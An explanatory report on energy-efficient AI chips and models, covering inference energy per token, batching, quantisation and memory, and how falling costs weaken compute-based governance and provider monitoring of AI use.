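# Energy-efficient AI hardware and its effects on who can run AI and who can oversee it

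## What is energy-efficient AI, and why does it bear on oversight?

Energy-efficient AI uses less electricity than earlier systems to produce an answer of the same quality. Engineers achieve this by building chips that do more arithmetic per unit of energy and models that need less arithmetic per answer. Most writing on the subject concerns electricity bills and carbon emissions. Efficiency also matters for oversight, because many AI rules and monitoring arrangements are based on the assumption that capable systems need machinery that is large, expensive and easy to spot.

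### Basic terms

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights or parameters. A developer sets them through training, a one-off process in which software feeds the model enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights slightly whenever the model predicts wrongly. Training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, and running the finished model to produce answers is called inference. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, so a 500-token answer is roughly 375 words long. Every new token requires arithmetic with all the weights, or with only those the model's design uses for that token (the active parameters).

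The chips that do this work are accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Engineers count the work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. They measure energy in joules or watt-hours (Wh). A device drawing one watt uses one joule each second and one watt-hour, or 3,600 joules, each hour. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts inference at about 0.0001 to 0.002 Wh per output token, depending on model size. At that rate, a 500-token answer takes between 0.05 and 1 Wh, enough to light a 10-watt bulb for 18 seconds to six minutes.

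One training run uses vastly more energy than one answer, but popular models produce billions of answers. Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference*, cite an Amazon Web Services report that inference accounts for nearly 90% of the energy a model uses over its life. *Photons = Tokens* puts inference at 60–70% of all AI electricity use in 2024. These are shares of different totals, but in both, inference uses much more energy than training.

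Only those who hold a model's weights can run it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users reach the model through a service where the developer can log or refuse their requests and suspend their accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machine and modify it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The most capable models at any given time, open or closed, are called frontier models.

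### Three quantities that share the name "efficiency"

Operations per joule is a property of the chip. Leading accelerators become 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends (*Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, 2024). Epoch AI lists the Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, at up to 1.4 trillion operations per joule.

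The number of operations per answer depends on the model and the software around it. A developer can lower it without changing the chip, by training a small model to do the work of a large one or by getting the model to reach its conclusion in fewer tokens. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated that progress of this kind cuts the computation needed for a fixed test score about threefold a year. They inferred this from the prices of open-weight models, which many companies host in competition and so cannot mark up by much. They divided out the fall in hardware prices and attributed the remainder to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the figure for a test of graduate-level science questions as 3.22, with a wide 90% confidence interval of 1.54 to 6.75.

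Operations per dollar depends on the market as much as on engineering. According to Epoch AI (2026), the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Epoch AI also finds that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its 2016 P100 but does roughly 200 times the work, or about 37 times as much per dollar. Nvidia earns a high margin on its chips, so it could raise operations per dollar by cutting prices, without reducing the energy the chips use.

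These quantities combine by multiplication. Energy per answer is operations per answer divided by operations per joule, and cost per answer is operations per answer divided by operations per dollar. Take an invented model that needs 100 trillion operations for one answer, give the chip and the price round starting values, and apply the yearly rates above:

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
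| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operations per answer | 100 trillion | 33 trillion | 11 trillion |
| Operations per joule | 1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 1.96 trillion |
| Energy per answer | 100 joules | 24 joules | 5.7 joules |
| Operations per dollar | 100 quadrillion | 149 quadrillion | 222 quadrillion |
| Answers per dollar | 1,000 | about 4,500 | about 20,000 |

Better chips alone would have cut the energy to 51 joules in two years, and better models alone would have cut it to 11. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) made the same point about training, that gains in hardware and algorithms multiply and both matter over any meaningful period.

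Measured gains can be slower than those in the table. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) divides a model's accuracy by the power it draws, and found a 5.3-fold improvement between 2023 and 2025 for models small enough to run locally. Gundlach and colleagues quote a 3.1-fold improvement after controlling for hardware, which leaves a factor of about 1.7 for the chips. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, this measure changes more slowly than the resources needed for a fixed result. Prices have fallen faster than the technology has improved. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price of a fixed score fell five- to tenfold a year, partly because competition squeezed sellers' margins.

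### Why regulators turned to computing power

A government that wants to influence AI could try to act on any of its inputs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists the technical inputs as data, algorithms and computing power ("compute"), all of which require skilled people. Data and algorithms are information, so once someone publishes them, copies cost almost nothing. The paper gives the example of the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Compute, however, comes from chips, which are physical objects, and two people cannot use the same computing power at the same moment.

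The scale of AI training made compute a more appealing target for oversight. The computation used to train notable models had doubled roughly every six months since 2010, so the most capable models came from the few organisations that could pay for enormous clusters of chips. By the time Sastry and colleagues wrote, the US government was already regulating compute. It had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later, an executive order set an early compute threshold by requiring developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

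Sastry and colleagues focused mainly on training because frontier training happened at a few very large sites, whereas a single copy of a finished model needs so little hardware that nobody could reliably find every machine running one. They also advised regulators to exempt consumer-grade hardware, to protect privacy and avoid burdening ordinary users. Their scheme therefore depends on data centres being far more capable than everybody else's machines. They argued that it was feasible because of four properties of compute, and efficiency tends to weaken each of them.

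**Detectability.** A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and sits in a building that satellites can usually see. The largest known AI data centre today, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million such chips, by Epoch AI's estimate. But an inspector who recognises AI work by its size will miss work that has shrunk. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that methods for detecting inference calibrated to today's computing footprint will stop working as algorithms improve and highly capable models need less computing. Training might also escape detection, even without using less energy in total. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that newer methods could let developers spread a frontier-scale run over scattered hardware and arrange it to escape registration.

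**Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can unplug it or refuse to rent it out, and governments can use export controls to deny chips to whole countries. This works only on people who need those chips. If a model with worrying capabilities runs on ordinary consumer hardware, denying someone data-centre chips no longer stops them from running it. Sastry and colleagues warned that because the US export rules exempted gaming chips, buyers might use improved consumer hardware for the purposes the rules were meant to block. Efficiency gains also let a sanctioned buyer get more answers every year from the chips it already owns.

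**Quantifiability.** Officials can count chips, look up their specifications and express a training run as a single number of FLOP. That number mattered to them because it roughly tracked what the resulting model could do, but algorithmic progress weakens the link, since a run of the same size produces a better model the next year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds other ways to gain capability with few additional training operations, such as letting a finished model work longer on each question, or distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Raw operations also understate what newer hardware can do at inference. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The higher figure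 comes from an index that includes memory and the links between chips.

**Supply chain concentration.** In 2024, TSMC of Taiwan made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands builds. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. According to The Next Web (2026), reporting on a United Nations scientific panel, the United States has about three quarters of the computing power in leading AI supercomputers and China has roughly 15%. Efficiency can change which chips matter, even though it adds no new chip factories. Sastry and colleagues estimated that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of all high-end chips produced in 2022. If the other 99%, such as those in phones and laptops, become good enough for the models that worry a government, it could still restrict the chip supply, but only by rationing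 ordinary electronics. Efficiency also helps weaker suppliers. Epoch AI puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Better algorithms let Horinger do more with that capacity, although they do the same for Colossus 2.

### The central argument and two replies

The worry about efficiency and oversight is a chain of fairly simple claims:

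1. Each year an answer of a given quality takes less energy, and the model that gives it takes up less memory.
2. A smaller machine can therefore run that model: a workstation where it once took a rack of servers, and later perhaps a laptop.
3. Far more people and organisations own small machines than own data centres, so more of them can operate the model themselves.
4. Someone who does so sends no requests to a provider and rents no chips, which leaves fewer companies in a position to notice misuse, refuse service or answer to a regulator.

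According to *Intelligence per Watt*, performance per watt doubled every year and a half from 1946 to 2009, and work moved from mainframes to personal computers as a result. For AI to make a similar move, memory matters as much as energy. A model with 30 billion weights takes up 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which is more memory than most laptops have, and 15 gigabytes at four bits.

However efficient AI becomes, somebody has to release a closed model's weights, steal them or train an equivalent before people can run such a model on their laptops. Training an equivalent is getting cheaper too. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz give the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Sastry and colleagues, who made the case for governing compute, accepted that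 a given level of performance becomes "somewhat less governable" each year.

One reply is that the leaders gain from efficiency too. Heim and Pilz distinguish an access effect, by which more actors can afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, by which the same spending buys better performance. A company with a hundred times its rivals' budget benefits fully from the performance effect, so it still tends to reach new capabilities first, and a regulator who watches a handful of such companies still sees the most capable models. The price data are consistent with this. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, even as the price of achieving a fixed score fell. How reassuring this is depends, as Sastry and colleagues put it, on whether relative or absolute capability matters more. Watching the leaders is enough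 if the danger lies in having the best model, but if it begins at some fixed level of skill, such as enough to help design a pathogen, more actors will be able to afford that level as its price falls.

The other reply is that overseers benefit too, because they buy their computing in the same market. Much of the monitoring of AI is inference. A second model reads requests and answers and flags the suspicious ones, and testers run a model thousands of times to find out what it will do. Cheaper inference makes both cheaper. Heim and Pilz suggest that the owners of the strongest models could also use them for defence, by finding flaws in software before weaker models exploit them, though they add that attackers may keep the advantage in some fields, such as biotechnology. Providers can install monitors on their own services, but monitoring a private machine this way requires its owner's agreement.

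## Where does the energy of one answer go?

An accelerator's data sheet gives its operations per joule when the arithmetic units are fully busy. When a language model writes an answer for one person, those units are idle most of the time while the model's weights arrive from memory, and the chip still draws power. The energy of an answer therefore depends less on the amount of arithmetic than on how much data the chip moves and how many users each transfer serves.

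### Reading the prompt, then writing the answer

An answer begins with prefill, in which the model processes the user's prompt. Because the whole prompt is available from the start, the chip can fetch a portion of the weights once and apply it to every prompt token in parallel. For each token, the model also computes intermediate numbers that later tokens will need, and the software keeps them in memory as a working record of the conversation so far. Engineers call this stored context the KV cache, after the "keys" and "values" it holds.

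Then comes decode, in which the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the chip cannot work on them in parallel. For every new token it has to:

1. read all the active weights from memory;
2. read the stored context, so that the new token can draw on everything before it;
3. do the arithmetic and choose a token;
4. add that token's own numbers to the stored context.

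A model can process a 500-token prompt in roughly one pass through its weights but needs about 500 passes to generate a 500-token answer, so generating the answer (decode) usually takes most of the energy. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) varied the lengths of prompts and answers on an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, and found that each extra output token added about 1.7 joules, while processing the prompt (prefill) contributed a negligible share.

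Prefill, the stage when the model reads the prompt, takes a larger share of the energy when the prompt is long and the answer short. Part of its work grows with the square of the prompt's length, because the model relates each token to all the earlier ones. Pizzini Cavagna, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *SweetSpot*, ran models of 1 to 9 billion parameters on an H100 with prompts and answers of 64 to 4,096 tokens. Energy per output token varied by a factor of up to 33. It was lowest for short-to-moderate prompts with medium-length answers and rose sharply for long prompts or very short answers, where the energy used to read the prompt is divided among only a few output tokens. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports that longer outputs can lower the energy per token, by spreading fixed energy use over more tokens, while raising the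 energy of the whole request.

### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

A processor chip has a little fast memory built in, but a language model is far too big to fit there. The RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, has 96 megabytes of this memory, while the weights of a mid-sized model take up many gigabytes. The weights are stored in separate memory chips, and the processor has to fetch them again for every token.

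*From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) gives energy figures for an H100. One arithmetic operation takes 0.52 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and moving one bit from memory takes 11.68. Fetching a four-bit weight therefore takes about 47 picojoules. With one user, the chip then does two operations with that weight, a multiplication and an addition, which together take about one picojoule, so the fetching takes about 45 times as much energy as the arithmetic. During prefill of a 1,000-token prompt, the chip uses each fetched weight for 2,000 operations, and the arithmetic takes about 20 times as much energy as the fetching.

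These coefficients cover only data movement and arithmetic. A real chip also uses energy whenever it is switched on, even while it is waiting.

### A worked example

Take the 30-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier, which occupies 15 GB at four bits per weight and so fits in the 32 GB of memory on an RTX 5090. NVIDIA lists the card's memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read its memory, as 1,792 GB per second, and its maximum power as 575 watts. If one person is using the model and the card has to read every weight for each token, then:

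- reading the weights takes 15 ÷ 1,792 seconds, or 8.4 milliseconds, so the card can write at most about 119 tokens a second;
- at 575 watts, 8.4 milliseconds uses 4.8 joules;
- 1,000 tokens use 4,800 joules, or about 1.3 Wh.

Writing one token requires about 60 billion operations, which take 0.3 milliseconds at the card's rated speed of 209.5 trillion operations a second for 16-bit numbers. The arithmetic units are therefore busy about 3% of the time while the model writes. They are used much more fully during prefill, when the model reads the prompt. Reading a 1,000-token prompt would take about 0.3 seconds and 0.05 Wh, around a thirtieth of the energy needed to write 1,000 tokens. For the same reason, a monitoring model that reads a long transcript and replies with one word uses little energy.

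Now suppose the model uses only 3 billion of its parameters for each token, as a mixture-of-experts model might. The card reads 1.5 GB per token instead of 15, and both the time and the energy fall tenfold. The model still needs 15 GB of memory, because the next token may use different parameters.

Batching also saves energy. If 16 people use the original model at once, the card can read the weights once per step and use them to compute the next token in all 16 conversations. The step still takes 8.4 milliseconds, because the arithmetic for 16 tokens takes only 4.6 milliseconds and can run while the weights arrive. Each token's share of the energy drops to 0.3 joules. At around 29 users the arithmetic would take as long as reading the weights, and each additional user would lengthen the step.

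| | Weights read per step | Shortest time per step | Energy per token | Energy per 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 30 billion parameters active, one user | 15 GB | 8.4 ms | 4.8 J | 1.3 Wh |
| 3 billion active, one user | 1.5 GB | 0.84 ms | 0.48 J | 0.13 Wh |
| All 30 billion active, 16 users | 15 GB | 8.4 ms | 0.30 J | 0.08 Wh |
| 3 billion active, 16 users | about 12 GB | 6.8 ms | 0.25 J | 0.07 Wh |

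The two savings in the last row do not multiply, because the sixteen conversations use different parts of the model. If each token picks a tenth of the weights at random, 16 tokens together need about 81% of them. The model with 3 billion active parameters regains its advantage in much larger batches because each token still needs only a tenth of the arithmetic, even though nearly all the weights have to be read. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two real models of this kind on a B200, a recent Nvidia data-centre chip, each in its most energy-efficient set-up. The one with 3 billion active parameters out of 30 billion used 3.56 times less energy per token than a 32-billion-parameter model that uses all its weights.

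### What the estimate ignores

The 8.4 milliseconds is a true lower limit, but the 4.8 joules is not, because it is calculated from the card's maximum draw of 575 watts, and a card that is mostly waiting for memory may draw less. Including other factors left out of the calculation would raise the figure.

Cards rarely read memory at their rated speed. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) compared the actual speed of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each serving one user, with the speed that memory bandwidth would allow. With a short context, an L4, a modest data-centre card, ran one of them at 81% of that speed. The H100, which has 11 times the L4's bandwidth, reached only 27%. Chen attributes this to the computer's main processor, which has to launch each of the many small operations needed to produce a token. On a fast chip, these launches take longer than the operations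 themselves. To test this, Chen recorded the sequence of operations once and replayed it without the separate launches. The H100 became 1.26 times as fast and the L4 only 1.03 times, which supports the explanation. But the H100 still ran at only about a third of its theoretical speed, so launch delays cannot account for the whole gap.

Chen also found that storing weights in four bits does not guarantee a fourfold saving. On the L4, one common software method for running 4-bit weights cut the time per token by only 5%, while the best method made token generation 3.6 times faster.

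The estimate also leaves out the stored context. This hardly matters for one short conversation, but users in a batch share only the weights, and each conversation needs its own stored context. One of Chen's models, Mistral-7B, needs 128 kilobytes of stored context per token, or about 1.1 GB for a conversation of 8,192 tokens. Sixteen such conversations would take up 17 GB, more than the weights in the worked example, and the weights and context together would no longer fit on the card.

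Measurements on a desktop suggest the estimate is, if anything, too low. In *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs*, Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues (2026) ran 7-billion-parameter models one prompt at a time on an RTX 4060 Ti, a cheaper and older gaming card. The card drew about 118 to 130 watts and used 2.4 to 2.5 joules per token. That is half the energy per token in the worked example, for a model less than a quarter of the size.

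The rest of the computer uses energy too. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page recommends a 1,000-watt power supply for a computer with this card. *TokenPowerBench* (2025), which measured the parts of servers separately, found that GPUs typically account for over 60% of the energy. If that share held for a desktop, the card's 1.3 Wh would mean up to about 2.2 Wh for the whole computer. A private machine also uses electricity between questions. Zähl and colleagues' card drew 12 to 26 watts while idle with a model loaded. At 20 watts, a day of idling uses as much energy as about 360 answers of 1,000 tokens.

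### Why a busy data centre uses less energy per token

Someone chatting with a model on their own computer usually gives it one request at a time, so the full energy of reading the weights goes into each token. A popular service has enough requests waiting to fill a batch at any moment. With continuous batching, the software adds a new request as soon as an old one ends, without waiting for the whole batch to finish.

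The saving is large because a chip's power rises much more slowly than its output. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, ran the same kinds of requests through a server with eight H100s, first with a full queue and then one at a time. With a full queue, the server produced 11 times as many tokens per second but drew only 1.5 times as much power. Running one request at a time used 6.6 times as much energy per token on average, and between 2.9 and 18.5 times as much in individual cases. They tested seven configurations on one machine, so the average may not hold for other hardware.

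Chung and colleagues found that larger batches reduced energy per token by a smaller factor, three to five. In their tests, a B200 data-centre chip with up to 512 conversations in a batch ran Qwen 3 32B, about the size of the model in the worked example, at 0.15 joules per token. The private user's 4.8 joules per token is 32 times as much, even though the B200 was reading weights four times as large, at 16 bits each. Most of that gap comes from batching, and some from the better chip.

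A fair comparison has to include the data centre's overheads. Yang and Armour cite Google's measurements of its own service, in which host computers, idle capacity and infrastructure such as cooling bring total energy to about 1.7 times what the active accelerators use. That would raise the data centre's figure from 0.15 joules to about 0.26, still far below the private machine's figure, which excludes its own overheads.

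Larger batches make each user wait longer for each token, so a provider that promises fast replies has to keep its batches smaller. Long answers also limit batch size, because their stored context fills the memory and leaves room for fewer users. When Chung and colleagues gave Qwen 3 32B hard problems to reason through, the largest workable batch fell from 512 to 128 and the energy per token doubled. The answers were also 11 times longer, so each one took 23 times as much energy, 2,192 joules (0.6 Wh) compared with 95 joules.

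Anyone with enough requests to fill a batch can get this advantage, not only large providers. In *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, Knoop and Holtmann (2026) tested gaming cards, including the RTX 5090, as servers for small companies, with 4 to 256 requests at once and models of 8 to 27 billion parameters. They estimated the electricity cost of a million tokens at between $0.001 and $0.04. At their assumed price of $0.12 per kilowatt-hour, this works out at 0.03 to 1.2 joules per token. A small firm, or one person running dozens of AI agents in parallel, can therefore get much of a data centre's efficiency from a card in the office.

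Poor efficiency also does little to discourage private use. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, a thousand answers at 1.3 Wh each cost about 27 cents. The machine is the bigger expense. Yang and Armour compared four platforms at equal output and found that the accelerators cost roughly $24,000 to $34,000 to buy and $500 to $1,700 a year in electricity when run non-stop. Data centres have a strong reason to care about energy per token because they pay for billions of answers, but the extra electricity is a negligible cost for a private user who wants to avoid a provider's monitoring.

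### How much energy a correct answer takes

Energy per token is an incomplete measure, since one model may need ten times as many tokens as another to solve the same problem, or may fail to solve it. Yang and Armour's main experiment therefore measured energy and accuracy together. They tested 86 open-weight checkpoints (released versions of a model's weights) on seven benchmarks covering knowledge, science, mathematics, coding, tool use and instruction following. The checkpoints were published between July 2024 and August 2026 and ranged from 0.8 to 400 billion parameters. The six hardware platforms ranged from a single RTX 5090 to the server with eight H100s, and each model ran only on machines with enough memory for it. Every machine had a constant backlog of requests, and the researchers metered the GPUs while the models worked on the actual test questions, so the measurements included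 the energy used for every token a model generated.

On AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, 29 configurations scored at least 80%. Of these, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at medium reasoning effort on one workstation card used the least GPU energy per correct answer, 1.5 Wh. GLM-4.7 in reasoning mode on the eight H100s used the most, 50 Wh, or 33 times as much. Part of this difference comes from the hardware, because the two models ran on different machines. But when Yang and Armour ran the same configurations on four smaller platforms, the energy differed by a factor of only about four and the ranking of the models hardly changed, so the choice of model probably matters more.

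Reasoning mode, in which a model writes out a long chain of working before it answers, consistently used more energy. Yang and Armour made 44 comparisons of the same model weights with reasoning on and off. Switching it on multiplied energy use by about 3.7 on average and raised the score by a median of 4.5 points, though the score fell in eight cases. Some of those drops occurred because the researchers capped the length of answers, and reasoning raised the share cut off at the cap from 3% to 17%. When they raised the cap for four reasoning models, scores on the mathematics and coding tests improved by 6 to 25 points, but the models used up to 6.1 times as much energy.

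Token counts are a rough guide to energy use. Ranking two configurations by the number of tokens they generated gave the wrong order of energy use for 18 to 24% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Two of Google's models, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-E2B, generated nearly the same number of tokens on the same card, yet one used 23 times as much energy as the other. Within a single model, the last tokens of very long answers took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as the early ones, because the stored context had grown and fewer requests fitted in memory together.

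All these figures are for the accelerator alone. For the ordinary graphics cards and the H100 server, they leave out the main processor, its memory, power supply losses, and cooling. The choice of which parts to count can change which machine looks more efficient. The GB10, a small desktop computer from Nvidia, used 0.61 times as much energy as a large workstation card when the researchers counted only the GB10's GPU, without its memory, but included the workstation card's memory. When they counted the GB10's whole chip package, the ratio was 1.03. The measurements were also taken with full queues, which matters even more for private use. Someone who runs gpt-oss-120b alone, one question at a time, should expect to use several times the 1.5 Wh that Yang and Armour measured for each correct answer.

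## How have chips and models cut the energy per answer?

Because fetching weights uses so much energy, engineers have tried to make the weights smaller, fetch fewer of them for each token and keep them closer to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Some of these savings are available to anyone who downloads a model file, while others require a new chip or enough customers to keep a data centre busy.

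### Storing each weight in fewer bits

Developers usually publish weights as 16-bit numbers. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, most often eight or four. The software chooses a step size for a group of weights, divides every weight in the group by that step and keeps the nearest whole number. To use a weight, the chip multiplies its whole number by the step.

Suppose a group contains the weights 0.12, −0.50, 0.31 and 0.07. Four bits can represent 16 values, and a simple scheme uses 15 of them, the integers from −7 to 7. Ignoring signs, the largest weight is 0.50, so the step is 0.50 ÷ 7, or about 0.0714.

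| Original weight | Weight ÷ step | Stored integer | Restored weight | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12 | 1.68 | 2 | 0.143 | +0.023 |
| −0.50 | −7.00 | −7 | −0.500 | 0 |
| 0.31 | 4.34 | 4 | 0.286 | −0.024 |
| 0.07 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.071 | +0.001 |

No error can exceed half a step, which is 0.036 here, but that can be large relative to a small weight. The 0.12, for example, is restored as a value 19% too high. A model can tolerate such errors because each of its intermediate results is a sum of thousands of products, in which the errors partly cancel.

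A single very large weight makes rounding less accurate for the others. If the −0.50 were −5.0, the step would be ten times as large and the other three weights would round to zero. Modern formats limit this problem by giving each small group of weights its own scale factor. In MXFP4, an industry standard, 32 four-bit values share one eight-bit scale. *CertiSum* (2026) calculates that each value therefore takes 4.25 bits on average, and that 16-bit storage takes 3.8 times as much space. *Search Your Block Floating Point Scales!* (2026) reports that Nvidia's NVFP4 shares a scale among only 16 values and needs 4.5 bits per value.

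Both formats replace the evenly spaced integers with 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives, which are closer together near zero. MXFP4's scale must also be a power of two. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard rule for choosing the scale, which gives 0.125 for the four example weights. With that scale, 0.12 becomes 0.125, but 0.31 becomes 0.25 and loses about a fifth of its value.

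Such errors add up across a whole model. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) reports that MXFP4 cost Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models about 10% of their accuracy, and that a better rounding method brought it within 1–2% of NVFP4. Frumkin and colleagues tested two kinds of correction on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

- Rotation mixes each number with its neighbours before rounding, so that one outsized value becomes many moderate ones. A matching change to the weights leaves the final result the same.
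- Error correction rounds the weights one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to make up for the error so far.

Rotation helped MXFP4 substantially but often made NVFP4 worse, probably because NVFP4's smaller groups already limit the effect of outsized values. When Frumkin and colleagues used four bits for the weights and six for the intermediate numbers, Llama 3.1 8B matched or beat their 16-bit version.

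Accuracy falls much more sharply below four bits. In *Any-Rate*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) developed a method that lets one model file run at several precisions. At two bits, it was more accurate than earlier methods of that type, but the four test models still kept only 69% of their 16-bit accuracy. Four bits is therefore roughly the practical minimum for most users for now.

### What smaller weights save

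Quantisation shrinks the earlier example's 30-billion-parameter model from 60 GB to 30 GB at eight bits and 15 GB at four. Real files are somewhat larger because they include scale factors and because developers keep sensitive parts of the model in higher precision. Yang and Armour tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that occupied 61 GB at 16 bits and 31 GB at eight, and a 4-bit Nvidia model of the same size that occupied 19 GB. A 32 GB gaming card has almost no room for stored context after loading the 8-bit file, but the 4-bit file fits comfortably. Yang and Armour ran the 8-bit version only on machines with 96 GB or more. For private users, the smaller size often matters more than the energy saving, because it determines whether they can run the model on one card.

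The best evidence on energy is for 8-bit weights. Yang and Armour compared 28 pairs of 16-bit and 8-bit versions of the same model, each pair on the same hardware. The 8-bit versions used 27% less GPU energy on average, and all but one used less than their 16-bit counterparts. The median score fell by 0.15 points, too little to distinguish from no change. *TokenPowerBench* found a similar saving of about 30% for the much larger Llama 3 405B.

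Halving the bits saved less than half the energy in Yang and Armour's tests, probably because full batches spread the energy used to read the weights over many requests. The saving should be a larger fraction for someone using a model alone. Lee and colleagues note that bits per weight are the main factor in energy per token on a device that serves one or a few requests at a time.

These savings also require software and chips that handle low-precision numbers well. *Understanding the Performance and Power of LLM Inferencing on Edge Accelerators* (2025) tested Llama 3 8B on a small, low-power computer, where the 8-bit version used more energy per task than the 16-bit version. The 8-bit version drew less power, so it must have run for much longer. The 4-bit version used about 4.5 times as much energy as the 16-bit one.

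*Towards Green AI* (Basta, 2026), which measured ten quantisation methods on four Nvidia GPUs, explains how this can happen. If the software has to convert the weights back to a larger format in a separate step for every token, the conversion can use up the energy saved. The best methods combined conversion and multiplication in a single operation, and two 8-bit methods of this kind used as little as a quarter of the energy needed with 32-bit weights to write short texts. With good software, quantisation can save energy even on very small computers. Masthan Ali and colleagues cite an experiment on a credit-card-sized Raspberry Pi, where 3-bit and 4-bit weights cut the energy per token by up to 79% compared with 16-bit ones.

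### Matrix units and the memory beside them

Running a language model mostly means multiplying large grids of numbers. A general-purpose arithmetic unit needs a separate instruction for every few operations, and fetching and decoding each instruction takes energy. A matrix unit multiplies two small blocks of numbers in response to one instruction, so the chip spends that energy once for hundreds of operations. Nvidia has built matrix units, called Tensor Cores, into its chips for years, and Google designed its TPUs around matrix units of its own.

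Manufacturers now build these units for numbers with fewer bits, which need simpler multiplication circuits. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) lists 8-bit, 6-bit and 4-bit formats with shared scales that Nvidia's Blackwell chips can multiply directly. The RTX 5090 gaming card uses a Blackwell chip, so 4-bit matrix units are already in private homes. AMD's MI350X, a data-centre chip, also supports MXFP4, one of the 4-bit formats. However, shared scales need extra circuits, and according to *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference* (2026), which proposes a rival format, NVFP4's detailed scales substantially increase the area and power use of a matrix unit.

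Older chips can still run 4-bit models. The H100 has no 4-bit matrix units, so Yang and Armour's software expanded each weight to 16 bits just before multiplying. The chip then fetches less data but saves nothing on arithmetic. When it serves one user, fetching less data provides most of the benefit. In an experiment described by Masthan Ali and colleagues, switching from 32-bit to mostly 16-bit arithmetic cut GPU energy up to fourfold while the model processed the prompt, but hardly changed the energy per token while it generated the answer. Better matrix units therefore help most with long prompts and full batches.

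Faster memory helps when a model is writing its answer. In high-bandwidth memory (HBM), manufacturers stack memory chips and mount the stack next to the processor. Thousands of short wires can carry data between the stack and the processor at once, and sending a bit over these wires takes less energy than sending it along a long trace on a circuit board. Most leading data-centre accelerators use HBM, while gaming cards use cheaper memory chips soldered around the processor.

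Yang and Armour ran the same models on an Nvidia GH200, which has HBM, and on an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with the latest graphics memory. The GH200 used 23 to 39% less energy, mainly because it finished sooner, although its processor is a generation older. The two chips differ in other ways too, so the saving cannot all be attributed to memory. They also loaded two models that were too big for the GH200's HBM, leaving 57% and 91% of their weights in slower memory attached to the neighbouring main processor. A private user can run an oversized model this way, but in these tests throughput fell to between 4 and 22% of the trend for models that fitted, and energy per token rose 1.8 to 7.2 times.

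### Chips that keep all the weights inside

A processor doesn't have to fetch weights from separate memory chips if its built-in memory holds them all, but such memory takes up a lot of silicon. The 15 GB model would need about 156 chips if each had only as much built-in memory as the RTX 5090. Groq splits a model across many linked chips, and Cerebras makes a single processor as large as a silicon wafer.

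Both companies offer their hardware commercially. Nvidia, the market leader, reportedly paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology in December 2025 and announced a Groq 3 processor the following March, according to CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026). In *Taalas HC1*, kaitchup reports that a single user running Llama 3.1 8B gets about 2,000 tokens a second from Cerebras and 600 from Groq. An RTX 5090 could reach at most about 450 with 4-bit weights. These figures measure speed, not energy, and a system that spreads a model over many chips may still use a lot of energy per token unless it has many users.

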